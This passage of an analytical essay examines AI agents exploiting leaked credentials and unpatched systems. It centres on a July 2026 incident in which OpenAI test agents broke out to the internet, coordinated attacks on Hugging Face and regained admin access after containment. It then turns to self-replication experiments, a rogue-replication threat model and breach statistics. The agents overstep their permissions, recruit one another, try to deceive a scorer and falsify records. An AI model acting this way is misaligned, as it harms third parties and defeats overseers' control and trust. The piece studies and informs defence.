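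METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a joint review with the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that its agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face. The agents used one account as a relay and staging point and another for storage. They only read data in the remaining two, which didn't contribute to the attack. Agents in other evaluations had entered a few more accounts.

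### Eleven days before an alert led anywhere

OpenAI's security staff first linked the agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, a week after it had ended. An internal team had already noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, an alert led staff to agents that were misusing an internal service during an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to that service. They removed a shared credential, closed the route they knew about and let the cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

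The alert that finally led to an answer came on 19 July, eleven days after the agents reached the internet and nine days after they found the 14 credentials. It concerned unusual activity inside OpenAI, not the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored externally. They warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with an intrusion. This helped the two companies realise they were investigating the same event.

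Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' filters blocked the attack data. They then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines and used it to review the attack record in hours instead of days.

OpenAI now uses software to monitor its models' written reasoning as they work. The company estimates that this monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since some agents described their plans openly, but OpenAI tested the monitor on the same incident that prompted it to expand the monitoring. Alerting staff may also not be enough, since the person who received the June alert saw no need to stop the run.

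### What the exposed credentials contributed

The 14 credentials gave the agents access to ordinary user accounts, from which they could upload files. To get into Hugging Face's own servers, the agents also needed flaws in its software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes two of these flaws as zero-days. The credentials were security debt because their owners could have replaced them, but no one has shown that the flaws were too.

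A human attacker would have gained little from the credentials, since anyone can open a free Hugging Face account, but they may have mattered more to the agents. METR found that agents also tried to create accounts, and OpenAI told the reviewers that it had seen no attempt succeed. A leaked credential may therefore be most useful to an agent on websites whose sign-up process blocks automated visitors, because the credential's owner has already passed that check.

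Removing only some of the credentials wouldn't have helped much, because the agents would still have had an account even if 13 of the 14 had stopped working. Most of the damage fell on Hugging Face rather than on the people who exposed the credentials. Hugging Face could have searched the dataset for its own credentials, since the dataset was on its site.

The agents also took control of an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open without a login, and launched parts of the attack from it. The owner could have found this weakness, although the agents still had to exploit the program to gain control. The agents did not compromise Modal's own platform.

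Once inside Hugging Face, the agents spread largely by using credentials they found on its servers, and each credential gave them further access. These credentials had not leaked to the public. They count as security debt if they granted more access than each server needed, but neither company's account makes clear whether they did.

The clearest use of an unpatched flaw was on OpenAI's own machines on 19 July. Agents noticed that a computer they were running on had a recent, publicly known flaw. They retrieved the published exploit, adapted it and gained full control of the machine. OpenAI's report doesn't give the date of the patch, so the company may not have had a reasonable time to install it. On the same day, agents running on a different research model found a signing key that earlier agents had stolen and left in a readable place. The key still worked six days after the theft, and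 the agents used it to make themselves administrators again.

The incident is therefore strong evidence that agents will find and use leaked credentials without instructions. It is weaker evidence that old weaknesses are enough for a serious breach, because without the zero-days the agents would have had access only to 14 user accounts and whatever those users had stored. They would also have needed another way to upload files if they had not had the credentials.

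### Impossible tasks and long effort

Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. These 198 tasks make up 22% of the test, but they accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(93% ÷ 198) ÷ (7% ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

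OpenAI also found that agents that used more reasoning effort were more likely to join the board and to take part in the attack. This may be partly because agents that work longer have more chances to come across the board. Difficulty and effort are also hard to separate, because hard tasks take longer. But the agents rarely gave up, and over time they turned to methods further outside the task.

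The attack didn't improve the agents' scores. Most of them had already worked out the correct answer from public code. They had also read in the test's published description that the scorer would check how they got the answer, so they looked for a way to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check.

Some agents recorded doubts. One wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope", and then weighed the goal of finding a solution against the risk. Another paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions didn't cover an outside company. A third agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. Agents can evidently recognize that a credential belongs to someone else and still use it, so clearer labels would not have been enough.

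The conditions in the July tests were unusual. In a later experiment, OpenAI gave agents the instructions and supporting software that its customers' agents get, and their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by more than a factor of 100. But the July tests involved tens of thousands of agents. A hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of the 700 attackers, and one agent was enough to find the 14 credentials.

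### What the outside reviewers found

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

In July, OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to steal test solutions. The reviewers later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Many were already confident that their task was impossible, so a solution would not have helped them. They searched for exposed Hugging Face credentials to look for records of other runs of the test. Removing the answers from Hugging Face would therefore not have removed their reason for going there.

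The review also shows that one agent's discovery quickly changed what the others did. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined the attack. They recognised that it was outside their task, but reasoned that it would help their peers. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited agents that were nearly out of budget to carry out experiments that might ruin those agents' own runs.

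METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis. OpenAI chose the period under review, supplied the records and could remove confidential details. The reviewers did not examine the uses of credentials in May or the later break-ins on OpenAI's own network, and they couldn't question the research model directly. The records were so long that the reviewers had AI agents read most of them. Those agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The counts are therefore estimates, but the main findings rest on messages and reasoning that the reviewers could read themselves.

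### Other cases

Agents have also used exposed credentials on tasks unrelated to hacking. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that independent researchers traced a separate group of agents, apparently OpenAI's, that had permission to browse the web. The agents searched for exposed API keys and used them to get data from an FBI crime statistics website. Someone had left one of the keys on a little-known GitHub page.

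The harm was small because the statistics are public, almost anyone can get a key, and the agents only got around limits on automated access. But they also left one user's key in a public log on a university's website, where any visitor could copy it. Agents that use leaked credentials carelessly can add to the number in circulation. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment, so the attribution is based on the researchers' work.

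A case at Anthropic involved stolen credentials rather than exposed ones. In an evaluation the company disclosed in July, code that Claude wrote ended up running on a security company's systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the code copied credentials there and gained access to further systems. As in the OpenAI incident, the model seems to have been trying only to complete its assigned test.

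Such incidents appear to be rare per attempt. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic found this case and two other break-ins by scanning about 141,000 records of tests in which models may have had internet access, or roughly one break-in per 47,000 records. The first scan missed a batch of records, where Anthropic later found a fourth break-in, from January 2026. The rate is also a poor guide to how often this happens among agents that can communicate, since in July a single discovery drew in hundreds of other agents.

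### Could an agent live off leaked credentials?

All these agents ran on an AI company's own computers, and the company could stop them. A more serious possibility is an agent with no human operator that keeps itself running on other people's systems. METR introduced this threat model in 2024 as "rogue replication", in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), such an agent would have to earn money, obtain computing power, install and maintain copies of itself, and adapt when somebody tries to stop it.

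Leaked credentials and unpatched machines make this easier to imagine, because they could supply most of what the agent needs. A leaked login gives access to a system. An unpatched server with suitable chips, or a stolen key to a cloud account, provides computing. A leaked key to an AI service can replace money, because the agent can use it to get work it would otherwise have to buy. Owners will close some of these accounts and repair some of the machines, so the argument holds only if the agent also finds replacements at least as fast as it loses access.

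*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) states the financial condition. An agent pays for itself once its expected revenue covers the cost of running its model, storing its data and using outside services. A similar condition applies to copies. Their number grows if

attempts per day × chance that an attempt produces a working copy × days until somebody shuts the copy down > 1.

Suppose each copy makes one attempt an hour and survives for ten days, or 240 attempts. The number of copies then grows if more than one attempt in 240 succeeds. If owners shut each copy down within a day, more than one in 24 must succeed. All the copies can therefore eventually disappear, even when each is good at breaking in, if owners respond quickly enough or suitable machines are rare enough.

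### Tests of the separate steps

Early tests measured the steps of self-replication separately, without requiring a model to perform them all in sequence. RepliBench, published in 2025, covers obtaining resources, copying a model's weights (its parameters) out of its developer's control, installing them on new computers, and remaining there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a success rate above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but the test counted one success in ten tries as enough. If the tries are independent, a model that succeeds on only 7% of them would pass the 50% threshold.

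In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research gave an agent one instruction and the address of a deliberately vulnerable server on a test network. The agent had to break in, find a login on the server, copy over a model with its supporting software, and get the copy to answer questions. Open-weight models copied themselves, while closed models, which couldn't copy their own weights, installed the Chinese open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B. The table excludes attempts in which the agent refused the task.

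| Agent's model | Model it copied | Attempts | Working copies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | Itself | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | Itself | 48 | 16 | 33% |

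Breaking in was often easier than getting the copied model to run. Opus 4.5 found the login and took full control of the server in all 37 attempts, but produced only six working copies. Most of its failures came when it tried to start the copied model. Opus 4.6 largely overcame this problem three months later, and the test doesn't include any model released since March 2026, so the rates are probably out of date.

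The researchers also tested whether the copies could make further copies. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of attempts at the first stage, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. About one attempt in 1,000 would complete all three if the stages were independent, but the researchers didn't measure this directly because they restarted each later stage from a copy that had worked. In a separate demonstration, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B completed three stages without human help, spreading across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes.

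This shows that a freely available model can copy itself through a chain of vulnerable machines when it does not have to search for them. The researchers gave the agent each target's address, made sure the target had suitable chips and a login the agent could find, and added no defences. They acknowledge that real web applications rarely expose such logins, and that finding vulnerable servers with the right hardware is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

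The growth condition shows how much that obstacle matters. Nobody has published a measured rate at which attempts reach an exploitable machine with suitable chips, but suppose it were one in 1,000, and a third of those attempts produced a working copy. One attempt in 3,000 would then succeed. A copy that made 240 attempts would leave 0.08 successors on average, and the population would soon disappear. An agent that could recognise suitable machines beforehand would succeed far more often.

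Autonomous replication also takes sustained effort. In August 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum* argued that agents were far from ready because replication would require tasks of several weeks, while GPT-5 had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person about 2 hours 17 minutes. Air and colleagues cite METR's estimate that the length of task agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. If that trend held, four doublings would have raised the figure to about 36 hours by December 2026, which is close to one working week but still short of several.

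### Closed accounts, scarce chips and traces

One reason for doubt is that stolen accounts don't last once somebody uses them heavily. Many leaked keys have worked for years, but presumably often because nobody had used them enough to alert the owner. An agent that runs a model day and night produces a bill that could alert the owner.

Air and colleagues estimate that renting hardware for the smaller Qwen models costs $1 to $2 an hour. At that price, an agent using stolen cloud keys that each yield $200 before their owners cancel them would need a new one every four to eight days to keep one copy running. A key without a spending limit could keep it running much longer. A single loss can be as large as the $600,000 of AI credit stolen from METR, but people were behind that theft, as they were in the React2Keys campaign. No published case shows an agent without an operator covering its own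 hardware costs.

The July incident offers mixed evidence on whether agents can recover from losing access. After OpenAI removed their shared credential and rebuilt the affected service, the agents took only two days to regain internet access and set up a new message board. They later recovered administrator access with the old signing key. But they didn't get back in after Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. Activity on the board had already fallen sharply on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended at once. By then the agents had outside storage and relays, but their models still ran on OpenAI's computers.

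The best models are also hard to copy and run elsewhere. A closed model's weights are kept on its developer's machines, and OpenAI's account of what the agents took from Hugging Face and from OpenAI's own network lists credentials, code and data, but no model weights. Developers don't publish how large their best models are. If one took up 5,000 gigabytes, the weights alone would fill the memory of 63 H100 chips, which data centres commonly use. Renting those chips would cost about $160 to $250 an hour at the prices that Air and colleagues give. Qwen3.6-27B runs on one older data-centre chip, and its weights are free to download. In some of the experiments, agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine. An agent could therefore install a smaller open-weight model as its successor, though the successor would be less capable.

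An agent could also leave the model where it is and access it with a stolen key, which requires no special hardware. But the company that runs the model can then see the requests and cut them off. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes this dependence as the most reliable point for detection, because a highly capable agent has to send its reasoning through a small number of cloud providers, whose traffic can be monitored. The study, which drew on 14 interviews with specialists in security, intelligence and AI, also describes traces that outsiders can look for, such as leaked keys in public code and unexpected connections between servers.

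When Bollinger and colleagues published these methods in June 2026, they knew of no confirmed real case on which to test them. Within weeks there was a confirmed case, at least of agents acting outside their developer's control. The agents left many traces, and OpenAI's staff saw some of them in time but misjudged what they meant. The researchers who found the FBI case worked from public records without OpenAI's help, much as Bollinger and colleagues had proposed.

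Traces are less useful if an agent runs entirely on machines that nobody monitors. Air and colleagues point out that copying a large model looks like normal work in many data centres, and that their agents used several methods to do it. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas the Mandiant figures that Air and colleagues cite show that companies took a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. Agents can also falsify records. METR found that about 7% of the records it examined contained commands that differed from what had run. These cases were small tests meant to fool the automated scorer, but investigators rely on the same kind of record.

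### Whether an agent would try

An agent that could survive on its own might still have no reason to. Some models have tried to copy themselves in specially designed experiments. Air and colleagues cite one study in which over half of the models tested did so when they were under operational pressure and had access to a system that made copying possible. They also report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations up to the end of 2025, although its measure of the ability to self-replicate had risen from 5% to 60% in two years.

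The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test and did not behave as if survival were their aim. Some volunteered for experiments that crashed or ended their own runs because the information would help the other agents. The argument for concern is that survival is useful for almost any long task, since an agent that has been shut down can't finish it. Training agents to persist for longer could therefore make them try to avoid shutdown, even if nobody intended it. The July incident supports part of this argument, because OpenAI's agents sought credentials and computing power as means to another goal and were most persistent when that goal was out of reach. However, they did not seek independence from OpenAI.

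Developers have given self-replication less weight in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic dropped it in 2026 from the list of abilities that trigger stricter protections, and OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release.

A person could also start a self-copying agent deliberately. This removes several obstacles, because the person can pay for the first machines, choose a model that doesn't refuse, and supply a list of targets. The agent would need leaked credentials and unpatched machines only when it spreads. Air and colleagues think that even attackers with few resources may soon manage this, since every open-weight model and most of the supporting software in their experiments are public. Nobody has reported such an attack with an agent that carries its own model from machine to machine.

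Bollinger and colleagues give more immediate priority to agents that never escape. An organisation gives an agent legitimate access to its systems, and the agent goes beyond its task while its supervisors check its work less and less carefully. Today's agents already have the abilities this requires. The organisation pays for the computing, and the agent may already have permission to read files where employees have left old passwords and keys. The agents that used strangers' keys on the FBI's website were in much the same position, because they had an ordinary task, permission to browse and someone else paying the bill.

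## What breach and vulnerability statistics show so far

If AI agents are already causing more break-ins through old weaknesses, the increase should eventually appear in public statistics. The number of disclosed flaws rose sharply in 2026. Measures of attacks changed much less, but most of those measures cover only the period before that autumn's agent campaigns.

### A surge of disclosed flaws

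The most thorough comparison so far is a survey that Lbath and colleagues published in November 2026. They collected 503 statements about how AI would affect software flaws and checked the most common expectations against ten years of public records. These included 304,028 CVE records published since 2018, the dates on which CISA listed flaws as exploited, and repair dates from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports to vendors.

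By the end of October 2026, the year's CVE records had reached 89,749, more than double the number a year earlier. The monthly count almost quadrupled, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. Some of this increase may be due to issuers registering flaws more readily, since six issuers, including GitHub, Microsoft and the security firm VulnCheck, produced two thirds of it. But the count rose for every class of flaw and at about two thirds of the largest issuers.

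The share of records with a severity score of at least 7 out of 10 rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July–October 2026. A change in who issues the records doesn't explain the rise, because the share reaches 57% even with the mix of issuers held at its 2025 level. Measured that way, the share had already been rising by about four points a year, from 38% in 2023 to 42% in 2024 and 46% in 2025.

Severe bugs at least ten years old surfaced 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025. Most of this rise follows the general growth in bug records. The finding also covers only a small part of all software, because the researchers could date most bugs in the Linux kernel but only 2% to 3% of the others.

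An AI system is named as the finder in 2,290 of the records from 2026, up from 268 in all of 2025. That is under 3% of the total, but most records don't name any tool. The 2026 records credit 10,326 different finders, compared with 3,987 a year earlier, and newcomers received 70% of the credits. Their share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025. Finding flaws apparently takes less experience than it used to, which may be an indirect sign that AI is replacing scarce skilled labour.

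### Repair times count only what vendors repaired

The median time from report to fix has stayed under 120 days every year since 2016, even though vendors now receive many more reports of flaws. Lbath and colleagues could calculate this median only for flaws that vendors had fixed, so a vendor that fixes 100 flaws and ignores another 500 has the same median as if it had received only those 100. The latest quarter's median was 148 days, longer than the programme's 120-day deadline, but it is based on only 28 cases.

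No advisory in the sample credits an AI system, so we can learn little from it about how vendors handle AI-generated reports. Results from other programmes are mixed. Chrome fixed flaws from reports that credit an AI system in a median of 16 to 26 days, faster than those from its other outside reports. Of the 3,216 reports that Anthropic sent directly to outside maintainers, only 165, or 5%, had led to a fix by November. Some were probably too recent to have been fixed, but the low share shows how unrepaired flaws can accumulate while the median repair time stays the same.

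### Why one attack time is negative and another is flat

Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from a CVE record to a CISA listing was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) seems to contradict this. It estimates that the average time to exploit a flaw fell to −7 days in 2025, meaning that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch. VulnCheck keeps its own list of exploited flaws and measures the share that attackers had used by the day the CVE record came out. Its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) puts that share at 23.6% for 2024 and 29% for 2025, and its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) puts it at 23.4% for the first half of 2026.

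These results can all be correct because they time different events. Suppose attackers start using a flaw in Northgate's file server on 3 March. Northgate releases a patch and a CVE record on 10 March, and CISA lists the flaw on 13 March. Mandiant's method gives −7 days, VulnCheck counts the flaw as exploited on or before the day its CVE was published, and Lbath and colleagues record the three days between 10 March and the CISA listing. CISA lists a flaw only once a remedy exists, so the listing date can't show how long attackers had been using the flaw.

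Mandiant also reports a mean, while Lbath and colleagues report a median. If attackers exploit nine flaws 5 days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the mean is

(9 × 5 − 115) ÷ 10 = −7 days,

but the median is 5 days. One long-running secret attack can therefore make the average negative even when most attacks follow the patch.

Mandiant's average time to exploit had already dropped from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023, before AI systems were finding flaws in real software. Kutscher discusses the negative figure alongside spies' use of zero-days in network equipment, and does not consider 2025 a year when breaches resulted directly from AI. A zero-day isn't part of an owner's security debt, so the negative figure is weak evidence for the argument about old weaknesses.

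The flat median is weak evidence against the argument. Lbath and colleagues counted only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of the CVE record. This limit makes the comparison between years fair, because attackers have had less time to exploit recent flaws. But it excludes a 2019 flaw that attackers first use in 2026, which is the kind of attack we would expect if the argument is right. The median also doesn't measure volume, so it would stay the same if attackers used twice as many flaws at the same speeds.

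CISA's catalogue also omits many exploited flaws. VulnCheck runs real vulnerable machines as decoys. In the first half of 2026, attackers targeted these decoys through 61 of the flaws newly known to be exploited, and CISA had listed only 12 of the 61.

### Are attackers turning to older flaws?

VulnCheck also reports how old each flaw was when the first evidence of an attack appeared. The 2025 counts cover twice as many months as the 2026 counts, so the percentages are easier to compare.

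| Age of the CVE record at first evidence of attack | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet published, or published that day | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |
| All exploited flaws | 884 | 495 |

The bottom group shrank slightly, from an average of 160 per half-year to 148, whereas it should have grown if agents were making neglected flaws worth using. The two middle groups together rose by half, from 154 per half-year to 231, which helps explain why the median age fell from 120 days to 80. Owners could have patched most of these flaws, so attacks on fairly recent security debt did increase.

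However, the number of recent flaws also grew. Published CVEs rose 45% from the previous six months, while newly exploited flaws rose 10%. For every 1,000 CVEs published, VulnCheck added 27 flaws to its exploited list in late 2023 and 14 in early 2026. These figures show that, up to June 2026, attackers used more flaws because more were available, and did not exploit old ones more heavily.

That conclusion could change, because proof of exploitation often surfaces well after a flaw is published, as Garrity (2026) warns in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*. The same analysis found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI (1.3%), about the same rate as for other flaws.

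A more basic limitation is that the table counts each flaw only once, at its first known use. Verizon examined 991 flaws from CISA's catalogue that attackers had used in the previous year. Nearly half were attacked almost constantly, on 96% of days on average, and about 80% of that group had CVE numbers from before 2024. If attackers used those old flaws against ten times as many owners, the table would not show the increase.

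### How intruders got in

Verizon classifies breaches by the earliest step its analysts can identify. In its 2026 report, attackers got in by exploiting flaws in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. Credential abuse fell from 22% to 13%. Flaws overtook credential abuse for the first time in the report's 19 years.

The fall in credential abuse fits badly with the idea that old leaked passwords are causing more and more break-ins, though part of the fall comes from a new category. Verizon now separately counts pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to persuade someone, such as a help-desk worker, to give them access. These cases often involve credentials too. Under the old categories, credential abuse would have been 16%, still more than a quarter below the previous year's figure.

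Verizon also collected more data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns, which could have changed the shares. Suppose a sample has 1,000 breaches, 200 through flaws and 220 through credentials. Adding 160 victims of one campaign that used a single flaw would raise the share for flaws from 20% to 31%. The share for credentials would fall from 22% to 19%, even though the number of breaches through credentials had not changed.

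Other samples confirm that flaws are a leading way into systems, but they don't show that this is new. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) puts exploits first for the sixth year in a row, at 32% of the firm's investigations in 2025. IBM's figure was 40%, according to ComplexDiscovery. By contrast, Palo Alto Networks reports that identity weaknesses, which include stolen credentials, played a material role in almost 90% of its investigations.

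The difference comes largely from what each firm counts. If an intruder exploits a firewall flaw and then logs in to the network with a password found there, only the flaw counts as the way in. When Verizon counted credential abuse at any stage, it appeared in 39% of breaches, more than any other method. The first step can also be hidden. In 30% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, twice the previous year's share, the gang took over access that another group had gained, possibly with a stolen password.

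Recently stolen passwords may matter more than old ones. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that among ransomware victims with an earlier credential leak, half had a leak within 95 days before the attack. This timing suggests that criminals trade infostealer data soon after stealing it rather than search through ten-year-old passwords, though the leaks didn't necessarily cause the attacks.

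Some exploited flaws were not security debt. VulnCheck (2026) found that 56% of the 2025 flaws linked to ransomware were first discovered because attackers were already exploiting them as zero-days. System owners had no patch to install at that point, though later victims may have had one.

The shift from using credentials to exploiting flaws in Verizon's 2025 breach data is not evidence that AI is reshaping cybersecurity. The data end in October 2025, before the boom in AI-assisted flaw-hunting, and Help Net Security attributes the rise in exploitation to slow patching. In its press release, Verizon (2026) acknowledges that the data predate the latest models but still describes AI as "fundamentally reshaping the cybersecurity industry", which may be true in 2026.

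### Why attacks may look steadier than expected

One possible explanation is that defenders have kept pace. This is plausible for large vendors, which have shipped many more fixes without taking longer on each one. It is less plausible for the organisations that have to install those fixes, because Verizon found that they were falling behind before the surge began.

Another possible explanation is that few attackers had started using agents by the time the data ended. The attack times from Lbath and colleagues cover CVE records only up to mid-July 2026, and VulnCheck's figures stop in June. The agent attacks on online shops took place in September, and the React2Keys thefts in November. None of these statistics would include a change that began that autumn.

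Another possibility is that agents are already causing more break-ins that don't appear in the records. React2Keys used a flaw that CISA had listed in 2025, the FortiGate attacker used weak passwords, and the agents that attacked the shops often exploited mistakes with no CVE number. None of these attacks would have added a new flaw to CISA's catalogue. Even a complete list of breaches might not show the change at first, because the 27 shops would make up about 0.1% of the 22,000 breaches in Verizon's report.

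Investigators also can't easily recognise an AI-assisted attack from its methods. According to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR*, Verizon used Anthropic's records of 793 malicious users to study what attackers asked AI to do. Verizon found that the typical piece of AI-assisted malware did something that 55 known examples already did, and that fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved uncommon techniques. Counting published exploits doesn't help much either, because VulnCheck attributes much of their growth in 2025 to AI-written code, some of which doesn't work.

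Better measurements could separate these explanations, because each predicts a different combination of results.

| Measurement | Defenders have kept pace | Few attackers use agents | The records miss agent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on decoy machines | Rise and become more varied | Change little | Rise and become more varied |
| Break-ins and losses at real organisations | Stay level | Stay level | Rise |
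| Attacks on flaws that had been quiet for a year | Rise, but mostly fail | Change little | Rise and often succeed |

Decoys show what attackers try, whether or not real owners have protected themselves. The most useful decoys would contain something a simple script is likely to miss, such as a password in the middle of an ordinary document. If intruders found such passwords more often each month, that would suggest they were using agents more, although a patient person could find them too.

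Verizon has published a baseline for how often attackers return to a flaw after a period without attacks, based on about 1.4 million observations of roughly 1,000 flaws over six years. The chance that attackers will use a flaw again in the next 30 days falls by about half once it has gone 30 days without attacks. It halves again at 90 days and again at around nine months. After about a year, it is no higher than for a flaw with no recorded attacks. Verizon attributes this to attackers' limited capacity to develop and maintain exploits, and warns that AI could change it. If agents make maintaining exploits much less work, attackers should return to old flaws more often than the baseline predicts. Comparing new data with the baseline would be a fairly direct test of whether a shortage of attacker labour has been protecting unpatched machines.

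Ransomware, fraud and insurance figures could show whether successful attacks are increasing, regardless of how intruders got in. Verizon reports that ransomware featured in 48% of the breaches it studied in the year to October 2025, up from 44%. But it also reports that 69% of victims didn't pay, and that the median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875. Ransomware's share of breaches is a poor measure of how common ransomware is, because the share can rise when other breaches become rarer or when researchers collect more ransomware cases.

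Insurers could provide a better measure by reporting claims per 1,000 policies, since they know how many customers didn't suffer a break-in. They would need to report small and large firms separately, because cheap agents should mostly add small firms to the victims. Claims data would still leave out uninsured victims, thefts that nobody has noticed, and break-ins in which agents take nothing of value.

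## Whether defenders can clear the backlog first

The models that write exploits can also find flaws, draft patches and search old files for forgotten keys, so they save labour for owners as well as attackers. But the backlog shrinks only if owners remove weaknesses faster than new ones appear. The argument's fourth premise is that owners won't clear the backlog before attackers learn to use what is left.

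### The case for defenders

A system's owner can have an agent log in, read the source code and settings, and search for weeks without anyone trying to stop it. An outsider with the same agent has to discover most of the information the owner already has. Agents in the AGENTCYBERRANGE tests did noticeably better when they had a map of the network and a list of its flaws, and many owners could supply both on the first day.

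Owners can also disable every copy of a leaked credential in one step, by canceling it at the service that issued it. A software fix, by contrast, has to reach every machine that runs the software.

Agents have become good at writing fixes too. Lbath and colleagues cite OpenAI's Defense Factory, which repairs software for selected partners. By OpenAI's own count, only 0.53% of the fixes needed rolling back, but few other developers report how many of their patches hold up. On a benchmark of real flaws, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash fixed 80%, almost as many as each of two closed OpenAI models, so defenders may not need the most expensive models for this work.

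Whether such repairs make software safer in the long run depends on how many flaws it has. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws that agents could find, and its vendor has fixed 900. If an attacker's agent finds one of the 1,000 at random, there is a 10% chance that it is still unfixed. If the program has 100,000 such flaws, that chance is 99% after the same 900 repairs. The evidence on whether flaws run out is mixed. Lbath and colleagues cite one study in which flaws in OpenBSD became rarer after years of audits and another that found no clear decline in mature software. In the code whose age they could establish, the 2026 records show no sign that old flaws are running out.

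Credentials are easier for defenders in this respect. Somebody issued every key a company uses, so the number of keys is finite, even if nobody has kept a list.

### The case against

Atkinson points out that a defender has to fix every weakness and install every fix, while an attacker needs only one that the defender has missed. Agents could make this worse by searching more thoroughly. Suppose a company has ten weaknesses, and an intruder has an independent 10% chance of finding and using each. The chance that at least one works is 65%, and fixing five of them reduces it to 41%. If an agent has a 60% chance with each, a break-in is almost certain, and fixing five only reduces the chance to 99%. Partial repairs therefore protect a company less against more thorough attackers, unless the repairs block a step that many attack routes share.

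Cancelling an old key can also cause damage. GitGuardian says leaked secrets stay valid for so long because teams can't replace them without risking an outage. If a hospital cancels a leaked key from 2017 without knowing that a program uses it to send laboratory results to the wards every night, doctors may have no results the next morning.

A safer method is to create a second key, move each known program to it, and watch the issuer's log for anything that still uses the first. Amazon's cloud service makes this possible by allowing two active keys per user. The hospital can then disable the old key without deleting it, so staff can restore it within minutes if something breaks. But a program that runs once a year may not appear in the log for eleven months, and a thief can use the old key while the hospital waits. Agents could do much of the tracing, which consists of reading logs and old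 code, but someone still has to accept the risk of being wrong about the laboratory results.

### Making leaked credentials worthless

The measures that follow remove different parts of the backlog, and they matter even to an owner who patches everything. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that intruders exploited no software flaw in 83% of the incidents in which they raised their level of access. They relied more on stolen credentials, incorrect settings and accounts with excessive permissions.

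**Automatic revocation.** GitHub compares newly published code with the key formats that issuers have registered and notifies the issuer of any match. The issuer can then cancel the key without waiting for the owner, which can keep new leaks from adding to the backlog. This has to happen within seconds, because strangers used some keys in the decoy experiments within one or two minutes. Issuers also fear that cancelling keys will cause outages for their customers, so Amazon blocks some of the actions that thieves favour and leaves the key otherwise working.

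Many keys evidently don't get this treatment, since most of the working secrets GitGuardian found in 2025 apparently stayed valid into 2026. Passwords and other strings without a recognisable format have no issuer for GitHub to notify. Scanning public code also misses leaks elsewhere. According to GitGuardian, about 28% of incidents occur entirely outside code, in places such as workplace chat, and more than half of those in collaboration tools are critical.

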